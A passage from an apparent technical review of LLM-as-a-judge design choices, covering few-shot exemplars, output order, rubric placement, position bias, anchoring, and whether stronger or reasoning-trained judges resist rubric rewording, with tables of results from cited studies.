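The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, also limits the finding. Its kappa with the consensus was between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with about 0.69 between the two annotators. A judge that is uncertain about many items has more borderline verdicts that exemplars can flip. The result shows that exemplars can have a large effect, but the effect might be much smaller with a better judge.

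### Balanced examples with larger judges

A balanced set of examples can still change verdicts, because examples also convey a standard. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had four judges decide whether responses were aligned or misaligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They then added four examples to the same prompt, alternating between the two verdicts, with one clear case and one borderline case for each.

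Agreement in the table means agreement with expert labels. The last two columns cover 711 responses that the experts had labeled partially aligned. The judge still had to give each of these one of the two verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement, no exemplars | Agreement, four exemplars | Borderline called aligned, no exemplars | Borderline called aligned, four exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 89.7% | 38% | 41% |
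| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 89.5% | 45% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.6% | 88.3% | 53% | 59% |
| Fanar 27B | 85.1% | 87.6% | 91% | 76% |

Fanar, a Qatari model, improved most with examples in the prompt, catching 45% of misaligned responses instead of 26%. Its safety filter blocked about a third of the requests, so its figures cover fewer items. Grok's agreement hardly changed, but with the examples it rated about six more of every hundred borderline responses as aligned. Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly changed how strict the judges were, and did less to help them detect violations. They tested one set of examples and had no repeat baseline, so the small differences for the other two judges could be noise.

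Stronger judges show a similar pattern. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 600 answers to very difficult questions. The judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the response matched it. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the amount of detail in the prompt barely affected it. But wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of errors under a minimal prompt and 52.4% under a long prompt with examples.

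This shift involves few verdicts. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 items. Under the minimal prompt, about 17 of those would be wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections, and under the long prompt about 11 and 10. The acceptance rate would fall by only two percentage points. The long prompt also added detailed instructions and a reasoning procedure, so the study doesn't show that the examples caused the change. The researchers also took most of their correct labels from near-unanimous verdicts by the judges themselves, which could hide errors that all the judges share.

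In the same study, longer prompts with fuller instructions and more examples raised agreement with human ratings of toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect. A shorter prompt with three examples reached only 0.916. Agreement on sentiment, which people disagree about less, stayed at about 0.96 under every prompt. Examples seem to help more when the standard is open to interpretation.

### Examples in pairwise judging

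If most examples in a pairwise prompt choose the first response, majority-label bias makes the judge favor whichever response comes first. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results should largely cancel this preference. Suppose two responses are equally good and the examples raise the probability of "first" to 0.7. The judge then chooses response A with probability 0.7 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, which averages to 0.5.

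Swapping the order of the two responses can't cancel a bias toward a kind of response. If the longer response wins in every example in the prompt, the judge might treat length as part of the standard and favour the longer response in either position. None of the pairwise studies below tested this, although such a bias would affect preference labels.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI feedback, varied both the instructions and the examples in a labelling prompt. The judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, saw each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities for "1" and "2". The base instruction essentially asked which response was better, while the detailed one resembled the guidance given to human raters. The table shows the judge's agreement with human preferences.

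| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no exemplars | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, 1 exemplar | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base, 2 exemplars | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, no exemplars | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, 1 exemplar | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, 2 exemplars | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, 8 exemplars | 69.8% | not reported | not reported |

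Examples helped only with judging harmlessness. Lee and colleagues drew ten examples at random for the summaries to check that they hadn't just picked a bad one, and the best of the ten only matched the prompt without examples. They suggest that the judge could already recognize a good summary and that the examples were a distraction.

Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Many of the small declines could be due to chance, but the fall of 7.6 points with eight examples is far too large for chance to explain. The detailed instruction raised agreement by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness.

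Using many examples does not seem to harm verdicts in every case. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that GPT-4o's evaluations still improved with 256 and 512 examples, although their consistency did not improve further.

More recent pairwise tests also found improvements, mainly on hard comparisons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave small Qwen3 judges three, five or seven labelled pairs and tested them with the answers in both orders. With seven, the 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 60.1% to 69.4% on difficult chat comparisons and from 84.2% to 91.7% on safety, but fell from 95.1% to 94.3% on ordinary chat. The examples multiplied the computation by about eight. On safety, a written rubric worked better than the examples, reaching 95.3% with only about a quarter more computation than the plain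 prompt.

Examples have a clearer advantage when nobody has written the standard down. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict the choices of individual annotators, who could prefer either response or neither. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier each received one to eight of a person's earlier judgements and predicted that person's verdicts on 60 new pairs. The researchers balanced the examples' labels whenever they gave more than one, so the gains are unlikely to come from copying how often the person chose each option.

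In a study by He and colleagues, the best combination of judge and examples matched the annotators 9.9 percentage points more often than a judge without examples. This was the top result among many settings, and the researchers drew only one set of examples for each person and condition. The largest gains came from including the annotator's spoken explanation of each choice, while including records of how the annotator had moved through the interface often made predictions worse. Developers have also tried using examples to correct for rubrics that drift away from human preferences, which a later section covers.

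## The order of rubric, reasoning and score

A developer who has settled the criteria, scale and examples still has to decide how to order the prompt and the judge's reply. In the prompt, the rubric can come before or after the judged text, and the criteria and score levels can each be listed in different orders. Moving an exception to the front of a clause, covered earlier, is a small change of this type. The developer can also tell the judge to write its reasons before or after the score.

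### Why a score written first can't use the explanation

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the prompt and the tokens already written. A score written first therefore can't depend on the explanation that follows it.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had judges rate sets of conversations from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems) in both formats. Suppose that in one set Maria says she has never been to Rome, and later describes her holiday there. A judge might reply:

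| Format | Reply |
|---|---|
| Score first | `{"score": 3, "reasons": "Maria contradicts herself about visiting Rome."}` |
| Reasons first | `{"reasons": "Maria contradicts herself about visiting Rome.", "score": 6}` |

These replies are invented, but the field names come from the study. In the score-first reply, the judge gives a 3 before writing about the contradiction, although it may have detected the problem while processing the prompt. In the reasons-first reply, the judge has already written about the contradiction when it gives a score.

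If x is the prompt, s a score and r a possible explanation, the probability of a score is

- score first: P(s | x)
- reasons first: the sum over all r of P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

Suppose the judge's reasons mention the contradiction in 70% of runs, which leads to a 6, and miss it in the rest, which leads to a 2. The average score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, although every run gives either a 6 or a 2. This matters to developers who read token probabilities instead of the printed score. Those probabilities reflect everything the judge is unsure about if the score comes first, but only the uncertainty left after the explanation if the reasons come first. A judge that has just mentioned the contradiction may be almost certain of its 6, so developers need to average several runs to estimate the 4.8.

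When a judge gives its score first, the explanation that follows is also a poor guide to how it reached that score. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that scores written first did not always match the reasons given after them, while scores written after an analysis consistently matched it.

### What tests of output order found

Chen, Chu and Nakayama used 25 sets of conversations with known faults, mostly repetition and contradiction. Higher scores meant worse conversations. One version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.26 with the score first and 5.34 with reasons first, so it was harsher after writing out the problems. A later version gave 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with reasons first, so the order made almost no difference. On one set of conversations, removing five special rules from the prompt, such as a rule to weigh the number of issues above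 their impact, lowered most scores and brought the scores from the two orders closer together. The researchers did not collect human scores, so they could not tell which order was more accurate. *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024) reports largely the same work.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's scores with human ratings. They asked ChatGPT to rate summaries and chat responses on four attributes each, and averaged 20 runs per rating. The table gives the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the human ratings, averaged over the four attributes.

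| What the prompt asks for | Summaries | Chat responses |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A rating, in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Asking for an explanation improved the scores even when the explanation came after the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a judge that has to justify its rating picks one that is easy to justify, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ratings. The wording of the prompt may also be part of the reason. When the prompt left the form of the reply open, ChatGPT still mostly answered with just a number, but those numbers agreed with human ratings much better than the ones it gave under the "score only" prompt. Asking for the analysis before the score gave the higher correlation on seven of the eight attributes, but Chiang and Lee did not consider either order significantly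 better.

Other comparisons disagree about which order is best. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, putting the analysis before the score did better on 85% of the metrics. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which searched for good combinations of prompt settings, found differences of less than 0.01 in correlation between the two orders. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the score first and Qwen2.5-14B with the explanation first, but both did best with no explanation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that its judge, OLMo2-32B, agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score first. This order also reduced the output from about 150 tokens per verdict to 10, since only the score was needed.

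Leaving out the reasoning is riskier for some judges than for others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation judges had been writing before their verdicts, and most became less consistent. On hard comparisons, Qwen3-30B's consistency results worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved. The test did not measure accuracy.

### When the judge reasons before its visible answer

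Some prompts, such as one in *BoRP* (2026), tell the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but require it to write the score before the rationale. A judge that writes only its visible answer therefore can't base the score on a written rationale.

A reasoning model, which works through a problem before its visible answer, could follow those instructions. Its score can depend on that earlier reasoning wherever the score appears in the reply, so the output format should matter much less. This is only an inference from how these models work, because the studies above that swapped the order used judges without a separate reasoning stage. The drawback for anyone who reads the explanations is that even when the visible reasons come first, they may justify a score the judge has already chosen.

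### The rubric before or after the judged text

Models also process the prompt in one direction, so a judge can take the criteria into account while processing the response only if the rubric comes first. But the judge has access to both the rubric and the response by the time it writes a score, so there is less reason to expect a large effect from prompt order than from output order.

Few studies have tested the effect of order directly. Wen and colleagues tried all six orders of the task description, the rubric and the judged text. They used summaries, chat, stories and short descriptions of hotels and restaurants. The table shows how far each order's correlation with human ratings was above or below the average across all six, in hundredths.

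| Order in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Task, rubric, text | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Task, text, rubric | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Rubric, task, text | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Rubric, text, task | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Text, task, rubric | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Text, rubric, task | −1.9 | −0.6 |

On average, GPT-4o-mini did better by 1.3 hundredths when the rubric came before the text, and Qwen2.5-14B did better by 0.5 hundredths when it came after. The results varied more than this across tasks, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 4.0, so neither placement has a reliable advantage. Starting with the task description seems slightly better for both judges.

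The study reports only correlations, so it does not show how many individual verdicts change when the rubric moves. The judged text and any examples and reference answers also moved together, so the test does not isolate the effect of the rubric's position.

### Preferring a place in the list of levels

A rubric that describes each score level resembles a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour an option because of where it appears. A judge that favours the last option would score too high when the list runs from 1 to 5, and too low when it runs from 5 to 1. This could explain some of the changes that Li, Dou and colleagues saw when they reversed the list.

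A judge may often pick the last level because many responses deserve that score, so counting those picks isn't enough to detect a preference for position. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separate the effect of position from that of the score with balanced permutation. For five levels, they take the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and rotate it (2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and so on), then do the same with the reversed list. This gives ten lists in which every score appears twice in each position. A judge that gives a response a 4 under all ten lists has picked each position twice, or 20% of the time. Any consistent departure from 20% shows a preference for position.

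The tests covered six open-weight judges and 2,816 items, drawn from two sets of chat responses, a set of stories (HANNA) and news summaries from SummEval. The table gives the results for the summaries. The gain is how much the correlation with human ratings improves when the judge's scores are averaged over the ten orders instead of over ten runs of the usual order. The last column shows how often this change in averaging altered which of four summaries scored highest.

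| Judge | Picked first level listed | Picked last level listed | Gain in correlation | Top summary changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 (not significant) | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 | 33.2% |

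The direction of the position bias depends on the judge. GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first level listed and Gemma-3-27B towards the last, while GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. A developer therefore can't remove this bias by choosing one order for every judge.

Judges can also prefer particular numbers, as the section on scales described, so Xu and colleagues fitted a model that separates the two preferences:

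appeal of a level = how well it fits the response + preference for that score + preference for that position

The probability of choosing a level is proportional to e raised to its appeal, which depends partly on its position. Position preferences had a standard deviation of 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. A one-standard-deviation increase in a level's position preference therefore multiplies its odds of being chosen over a level whose appeal is unchanged by about 2.1 (e^0.72) for Gemma-3-27B and 1.2 (e^0.15) for GPT-OSS-120B.

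None of the prompt changes tested removed the preference. Telling judges to ignore the order of the options left it about the same, asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%, and writing the levels as prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it the most, by about a third. Reasoning before the answer did not remove the preference either. For GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, a statistical measure of the preference fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

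Xu and colleagues also recommend scales of three or five levels, because position preference tended to be stronger with two or nine. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose by about 50% between five levels and nine on the story and summary datasets, from about 0.147 (calculated from their counts) to 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that it roughly doubled, from 0.114, but their five-level average also includes two other datasets, on which this judge's preference was weaker.

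### What averaging over orders gains

Averaging over the ten orders cancels the position preference by design. It also improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset that had them, and never clearly reduced it. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging helps only judges with a strong position preference, but their results support this weakly at best. On the summaries, agreement improved significantly for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference, and Gemma-3-27B, which had the strongest, improved less than Qwen3.5-9B. On the stories, Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest preference and did not improve.

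Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, as with averaging a scale and its reverse. At temperature zero, ten runs of one fixed order give nearly the same whole number, while scores from ten different orders can average to a fraction such as 3.7. Raising the temperature had a similar benefit for Qwen3.5-9B, whose correlation with human ratings of the stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 although its position preference stayed the same. A fairer test would compare the average over different orders with the average over repeated runs of one order at a higher temperature.

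Order can change which candidate ranks first, which is a real risk for preference labels, but ties probably also inflate the reported rates. Across the three datasets with competing responses, the top one changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, which the researchers attribute to the ordering alone. But with four candidates and whole-number scores, two will often share first place under the fixed order, and averaging then breaks the tie. That would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B's top summary changed on 38% of prompts even though position had little effect on that judge.

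Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, so exact balance was unnecessary. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave 8%.

### The order of the criteria

When a judge scores several criteria in one reply, their order also matters. Xu and colleagues rotated the six criteria for the stories and the four for the summaries, and kept the scale fixed. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list. The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. The same judge's scores for how engaging the stories were averaged 0.52 points above their usual level when that criterion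 came first, and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

Averaging over criterion orders improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 combinations. These prompts gave only a range of 1 to 5, with no list of levels, so correcting for the order of the levels would not remove the effect of criterion order.

It is hard to tell whether a criterion's score changed because of its position or because of the scores before it. The judges wrote one score per line without explanations, so a criterion in fourth place followed three other scores. Rotation also keeps most neighbours together. If relevance follows coherence in the original list, it follows coherence in nearly every forward rotation.

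### How one score affects the next

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) studied this carry-over by having GPT-4 score summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A summary can read smoothly and still misstate the source, so the two scores should often differ.

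The near-perfect correlation does not prove that the earlier score caused the later one, because GPT-4 might fail to distinguish the two attributes even when it scores them in separate calls. Changing the order is a better test, and it had a small effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo's correlation with experts on coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 last.

Carry-over can also make a rating more useful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had judges rate explanations of why a request had been denied. One question was whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, and a later one was about overall quality. The paper evaluated the ratings by AUROC, the chance that an explanation with advice that works gets a higher rating than one with advice that doesn't. For one judge, Luna, the quality rating's AUROC was 0.94 when the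 questions shared a prompt and 0.89 when each had its own call. The outcome question's AUROC hardly changed, at 0.96 and 0.97. Answering the outcome question first apparently improved the quality rating, so splitting the prompt to make the ratings independent would have made the quality rating worse.

An earlier score can also reach the judge through the prompt, for instance when a developer sends back a revised answer with its previous score attached. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt labelled the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a random previous score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave clearly lower scores with this prompt than with one that left this information out. Scores fell by 0.71 points for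 Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The share of passing scores from Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped by 22 percentage points.

The researchers describe this as a pull toward the previous score, but when they examined token probabilities for some of the judges, the exact value of that score made little difference. The judges may instead have treated any failing score as a sign of a weak text, which would be a reasonable guess, since nobody told them the scores were random. None of the previous scores were above the pass mark, so the study can't show whether a high one would raise the new score.

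A separate test on human-labeled company data is harder to explain this way, because the judges chose between categories. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, 10.2% of verdicts that had been correct switched to it. Warning the judge to disregard the earlier label improved accuracy in this test. For numerical scores, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop in the case where the researchers tried them.

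## Whether stronger and reasoning-trained judges are less sensitive

Many of the judges in the tests so far were small or cheap, so a developer might hope to avoid these problems by paying for a stronger one. A stronger model may have more parameters (the numbers it learns in training), belong to a newer generation, or have been trained to reason before answering. A company's latest flagship usually has all three advantages over an older, smaller model, so comparing the two can't show which advantage caused any difference in sensitivity.

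A judge can be less sensitive in two ways. Suppose a rubric says "Prefer the more accurate response." An invariant judge gives the same verdicts if a developer rewrites this as "Choose the response with greater accuracy." A resistant judge still chooses the accurate response over the confident one if someone adds "Prefer the response that sounds more confident." A judge can have either property without the other, and almost all the evidence below concerns invariance.

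### More parameters

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. The table shows the loss from rewording (the excess flip rate) for these judges and for two pairs of Llama models in the same data. An asterisk marks results below the researchers' 90% cutoff for agreement on identical reruns.

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
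| Qwen3 8B | 0.060 | 0.168* | 0.032 | 0.065* |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.042 | 0.204* | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.044 | 0.272 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 | 0.332 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.048 | 0.220 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.102 | 0.330 | 0.070 | 0.131 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.080 | 0.222 | 0.022 | 0.058 |

The researchers conclude that parameter count did not predict stability within the Qwen3 family, but the test could have missed a moderate improvement in stability with size. On factuality, the 95% interval is 0.020 to 0.098 for the 8B judge and 0.020 to 0.072 for the 32B judge.

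Qwen3's coherence results seem to get worse with size largely because the smaller judge's ratings are noisier. After a rewording, the 8B judge changed 44% of its ratings and the 32B judge changed 30%. On identical reruns, the 8B judge still changed 27%, compared with 2% for the 32B judge. Subtracting the rerun changes therefore leaves a larger effect for the 32B judge (28 percentage points) than for the 8B judge (17).

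In both Llama pairs, by contrast, the larger judge lost less on all four tasks. Llama 3.3 70B is also slightly newer than Llama 3.1 8B, which could explain part of the difference. Scout and Maverick are from the same generation and both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Maverick has 128 groups of specialised parameters to draw on and Scout has 16. These are only two pairs from a study of 25 judges, and the study doesn't single them out. They suggest that extra parameters help in some model families, but the Qwen3 results show that developers can't count on this.

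In the scale-reversal test, Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of five benchmarks, and concluded that a larger model does not solve the problem. The differences on those four were only one to three percentage points, and on the fifth, JudgeBench, the 122B judge's deficit was about three points smaller. The 27B judge also repeated its scores only 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so noise may have hidden some of its sensitivity.

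It isn't clear which of the two models is larger in the relevant sense. The 122B model's full name ends in "A10B", which suggests that it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, while the 27B model presumably uses all of its parameters. By that measure, the 27B model, which has the smaller deficits, is the larger one.

### Newer generations

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ranked by stability the 16 judges that had interpretable results on all four tasks. The newest Gemini model came first, the two newest Qwen models came fourth and fifth, and Llama 4 Scout, which is also fairly recent, came last. The researchers draw no conclusion from this ranking, because the judges also differ in company, size and training.

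Comparisons within one company are a little cleaner, but their results also conflict. The loss was lower on every task for Gemini 3.7 Flash than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, falling from 0.100 to 0.016 on factuality and from 0.298 to 0.062 on coherence. The newer model was noisier on coherence, which would shrink its measured loss, but agreement across wordings also rose from 69% to 84%, so much of the improvement is real. The loss was higher on every task for Llama 4 Scout than for Llama 3.3 70B, but Scout uses far fewer parameters per token, so its newer training may not be the cause.

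Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined what a developer gains by replacing a judge with the next model in its series, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7B to 32B, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the three datasets of paired responses. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points.

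The stronger judges were less biased by the order and length of the responses. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs, Qwen3 1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. The MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%, with the highest rate from the newest release, M2.7. In a test that padded responses with irrelevant text, the score for bias toward longer responses was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

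Across the eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar correlated at −0.957 with the rate of position flips, but this is partly arithmetic. If each pair has one right answer, a judge can flip only by being wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that is right 90% of the time in each order can therefore flip on at most 20% of pairs, while a judge that is right half the time could flip on all of them. The same limit applies when the wording changes, so a more accurate judge has a lower maximum flip rate on tasks with clear answers. Ratings of coherence rarely have one clear answer, which may partly explain why even accurate judges change them so often.

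Yang and colleagues also report that stronger judges were more stable across prompts on LLMBar, but they give no figures. Their main experiments used one fixed prompt, so the study is better evidence about accuracy and position bias than about rubric wording.

Running a weak judge several times is not a good substitute for a better one. With Qwen3 1.7B, a majority vote of five runs raised accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The runs mostly made the same mistakes, with a correlation between errors of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. A standard formula shows how little such votes add:

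effective number of votes = votes ÷ (1 + (votes − 1) × correlation)

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes (5 ÷ 4.8). Repetition averages out random variation, but it can't remove a bias that appears in every run, including one that comes from the rubric.

### Training to reason before answering

A fair test of whether reasoning makes a judge less sensitive would run the same model with and without reasoning, make the same rubric edits in both conditions, and rerun every prompt to measure random variation in the verdicts. None of the four main studies in this section makes that comparison.

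Bellibatlu and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. Their judges include Magistral Small, which Mistral trained to reason, and the ordinary Mistral Small. The two had almost the same loss on coherence (0.124 and 0.126), while Magistral did worse on factuality and better on relevance. At most, this suggests reasoning training has little effect when reasoning is turned off. It is also unclear how closely related the two models were, because the researchers requested the latest version of each.

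Kim and colleagues compared gpt-4o-mini with gpt-5.4, which they describe as a reasoning model. gpt-5.4 had a smaller deficit (the extra score changes from reversing the scale, beyond those from rerunning the standard one) on all five benchmarks. But it is also newer, so reasoning training may not explain the difference, and some of its advantage comes from noise in its own scores. On JudgeBench, reversing the scale changed about 27% of scores for both judges. The deficit was 0.161 for gpt-4o-mini and zero for gpt-5.4, because gpt-5.4 changed just as many scores when it reran the standard scale. The advantage is more convincing on SummEval, where gpt-5.4's scores matched across the two scales 82% of the time and gpt-4o-mini's 65%.

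Reasoning might make a judge noisier, because small random differences have more chance to grow in a longer reply. A developer who switches to a reasoning judge could therefore see a smaller excess flip rate without getting more consistent labels.

Xu and colleagues' test of list order, described in the previous section, comes closer to a controlled comparison because it varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. Extra effort weakened the model's position preference but didn't remove it, which suggests that more reasoning can make a judge less sensitive to one type of prompt edit.

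### A frontier judge with no excess flips

The best evidence that a stronger judge can be unaffected by rewording comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Weng and colleagues tested it on 200 trajectories, using the same rewritten safety policies they gave four cheaper judges. Its excess flip rate over the three certified rewrites was −0.8%, compared with 1.1% to 7.6% for the others. Even moving exceptions to the front caused no excess flips.

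The noise correction may make the judge look slightly less sensitive to wording than it is. The researchers appear to have compared each rewritten verdict with the majority of three reruns, but they measured noise by comparing the reruns with one another. If a judge gives an unusual verdict on an item 10% of the time, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a new run will disagree with the majority of three only about 12% of the time. Subtracting 18% from 12% would give a negative excess flip rate even if the wording had no effect. This could lower the result by up to half the rerun rate, which was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its true excess could be as high as about 2%, still well below the 5% that the researchers considered important in practice.

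The result also covers only one policy. GPT-5.4-mini was stable under that policy but not under the second, on which the researchers did not test GPT-5.6 Sol. Weng and colleagues caution that testing one frontier model isn't enough to establish that invariance improves with capability.

### What the 31% figure means

Despite the lack of excess flips, the researchers rate GPT-5.6 Sol as "Fragile", with a score of 0.54 out of 1. The reason is that 31% of its flips were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear items after a certified rewrite. Their formula is

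score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of policy-switch flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

A negative excess flip rate counts as zero, and none of this judge's flips went in the wrong direction when the policy changed from strict to lenient. Its score is therefore 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.535, and the entire deduction comes from its 31% unreasonable share. GPT-5.4-mini scores higher (0.70) because its unreasonable share was 18%.

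Random variation alone could produce a share of about 31%. The judge saw five rewrites of each policy, three of them certified as equivalent, and half of the items with strict and lenient labels in the researchers' main sample were clear. If the 200 trajectories had the same split and flips were spread evenly, 30% of them (3/5 × 1/2) would count as unreasonable even if no rewrite had any effect.

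Random flips probably aren't spread evenly, though, because a judge should change its verdict more often on ambiguous items. If ambiguous items received twice as many flips as clear ones, the expected share would be 3/5 × 1/3 = 20%, and 31% would look more worrying. The share alone doesn't show how random flips are spread. It also ignores the number of flips, so a judge with two unreasonable flips out of three would look worse than one with 30 out of 100.

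The excess flip rate on clear items alone would show whether rewording changes GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on those items, but the researchers report it only for the four cheaper judges. GPT-5.6 Sol changes 6.3% of its verdicts, about one in 16, when the identical prompt is rerun. That is a problem in itself, but it isn't evidence of sensitivity to wording.

### Whether a faithful judge resists a biased rubric

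When Weng and colleagues replaced the strict policy with the lenient one, GPT-5.6 Sol changed 59% of its verdicts, all from UNSAFE to SAFE. The lenient policy called for changes in this direction, so the judge was broadly working as intended. But if someone had made the policy lenient by mistake, or to make an agent look safer than it was, following it would have produced the wrong labels.

The main argument against relying on a stronger judge is that a judge that applies every clause faithfully will also apply a biased clause faithfully. Suppose a rubric has a clause favoring confident responses, and in 40 of 100 pairs the more accurate response is the less confident one. A careless judge might mislabel 10 of those 40 pairs by applying the clause, while a careful one might mislabel 38. The numbers are invented, but they show how the judge that does better on a rewording test could produce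 the more biased training data.

The results so far don't show that stronger judges are more obedient. GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% is lower than the figures for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, but well above those for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The policy switch was also a blunt change, and subtler edits had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" gave an excess flip rate of 1.2%, and listing safe conditions first gave 0.6%. These rates don't measure whether the flips went mostly one way, so the edits may still have shifted verdicts slightly in one direction.

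A capable judge might override a biased clause. In cases described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro applied a sensible general standard instead of the one in the rubric. Those verdicts were mistakes, but the same tendency could weaken the effect of a harmful instruction. A judge that reasons before answering might also detect that a clause conflicts with the rest of the rubric.

Yang and colleagues found less length bias in stronger judges, but that bias is a preference the judges bring to the task themselves. A judge with no preference for long responses may still choose them if instructed to in the rubric, so the finding is not evidence of this kind of resistance.

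It would also be hard to make a judge resistant to biased clauses without making it less useful. Developers need judges to follow unusual but legitimate rules, such as requiring all user-facing text to be in Chinese, even when those rules conflict with the judge's general standards. A biased clause can look just like one of these rules, and the prompt may contain nothing that distinguishes them.

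## What agreement with humans can and cannot reveal

A developer who can't tell a biased rubric clause from a legitimate one by reading it will probably use the standard validation method, which is to run the judge on a human-labeled sample and check whether its verdicts still agree with the labels. The argument that this isn't enough has four premises.

1. Verdicts respond to edits of the judge prompt. The evidence for this is a flip rate above the repeat baseline.
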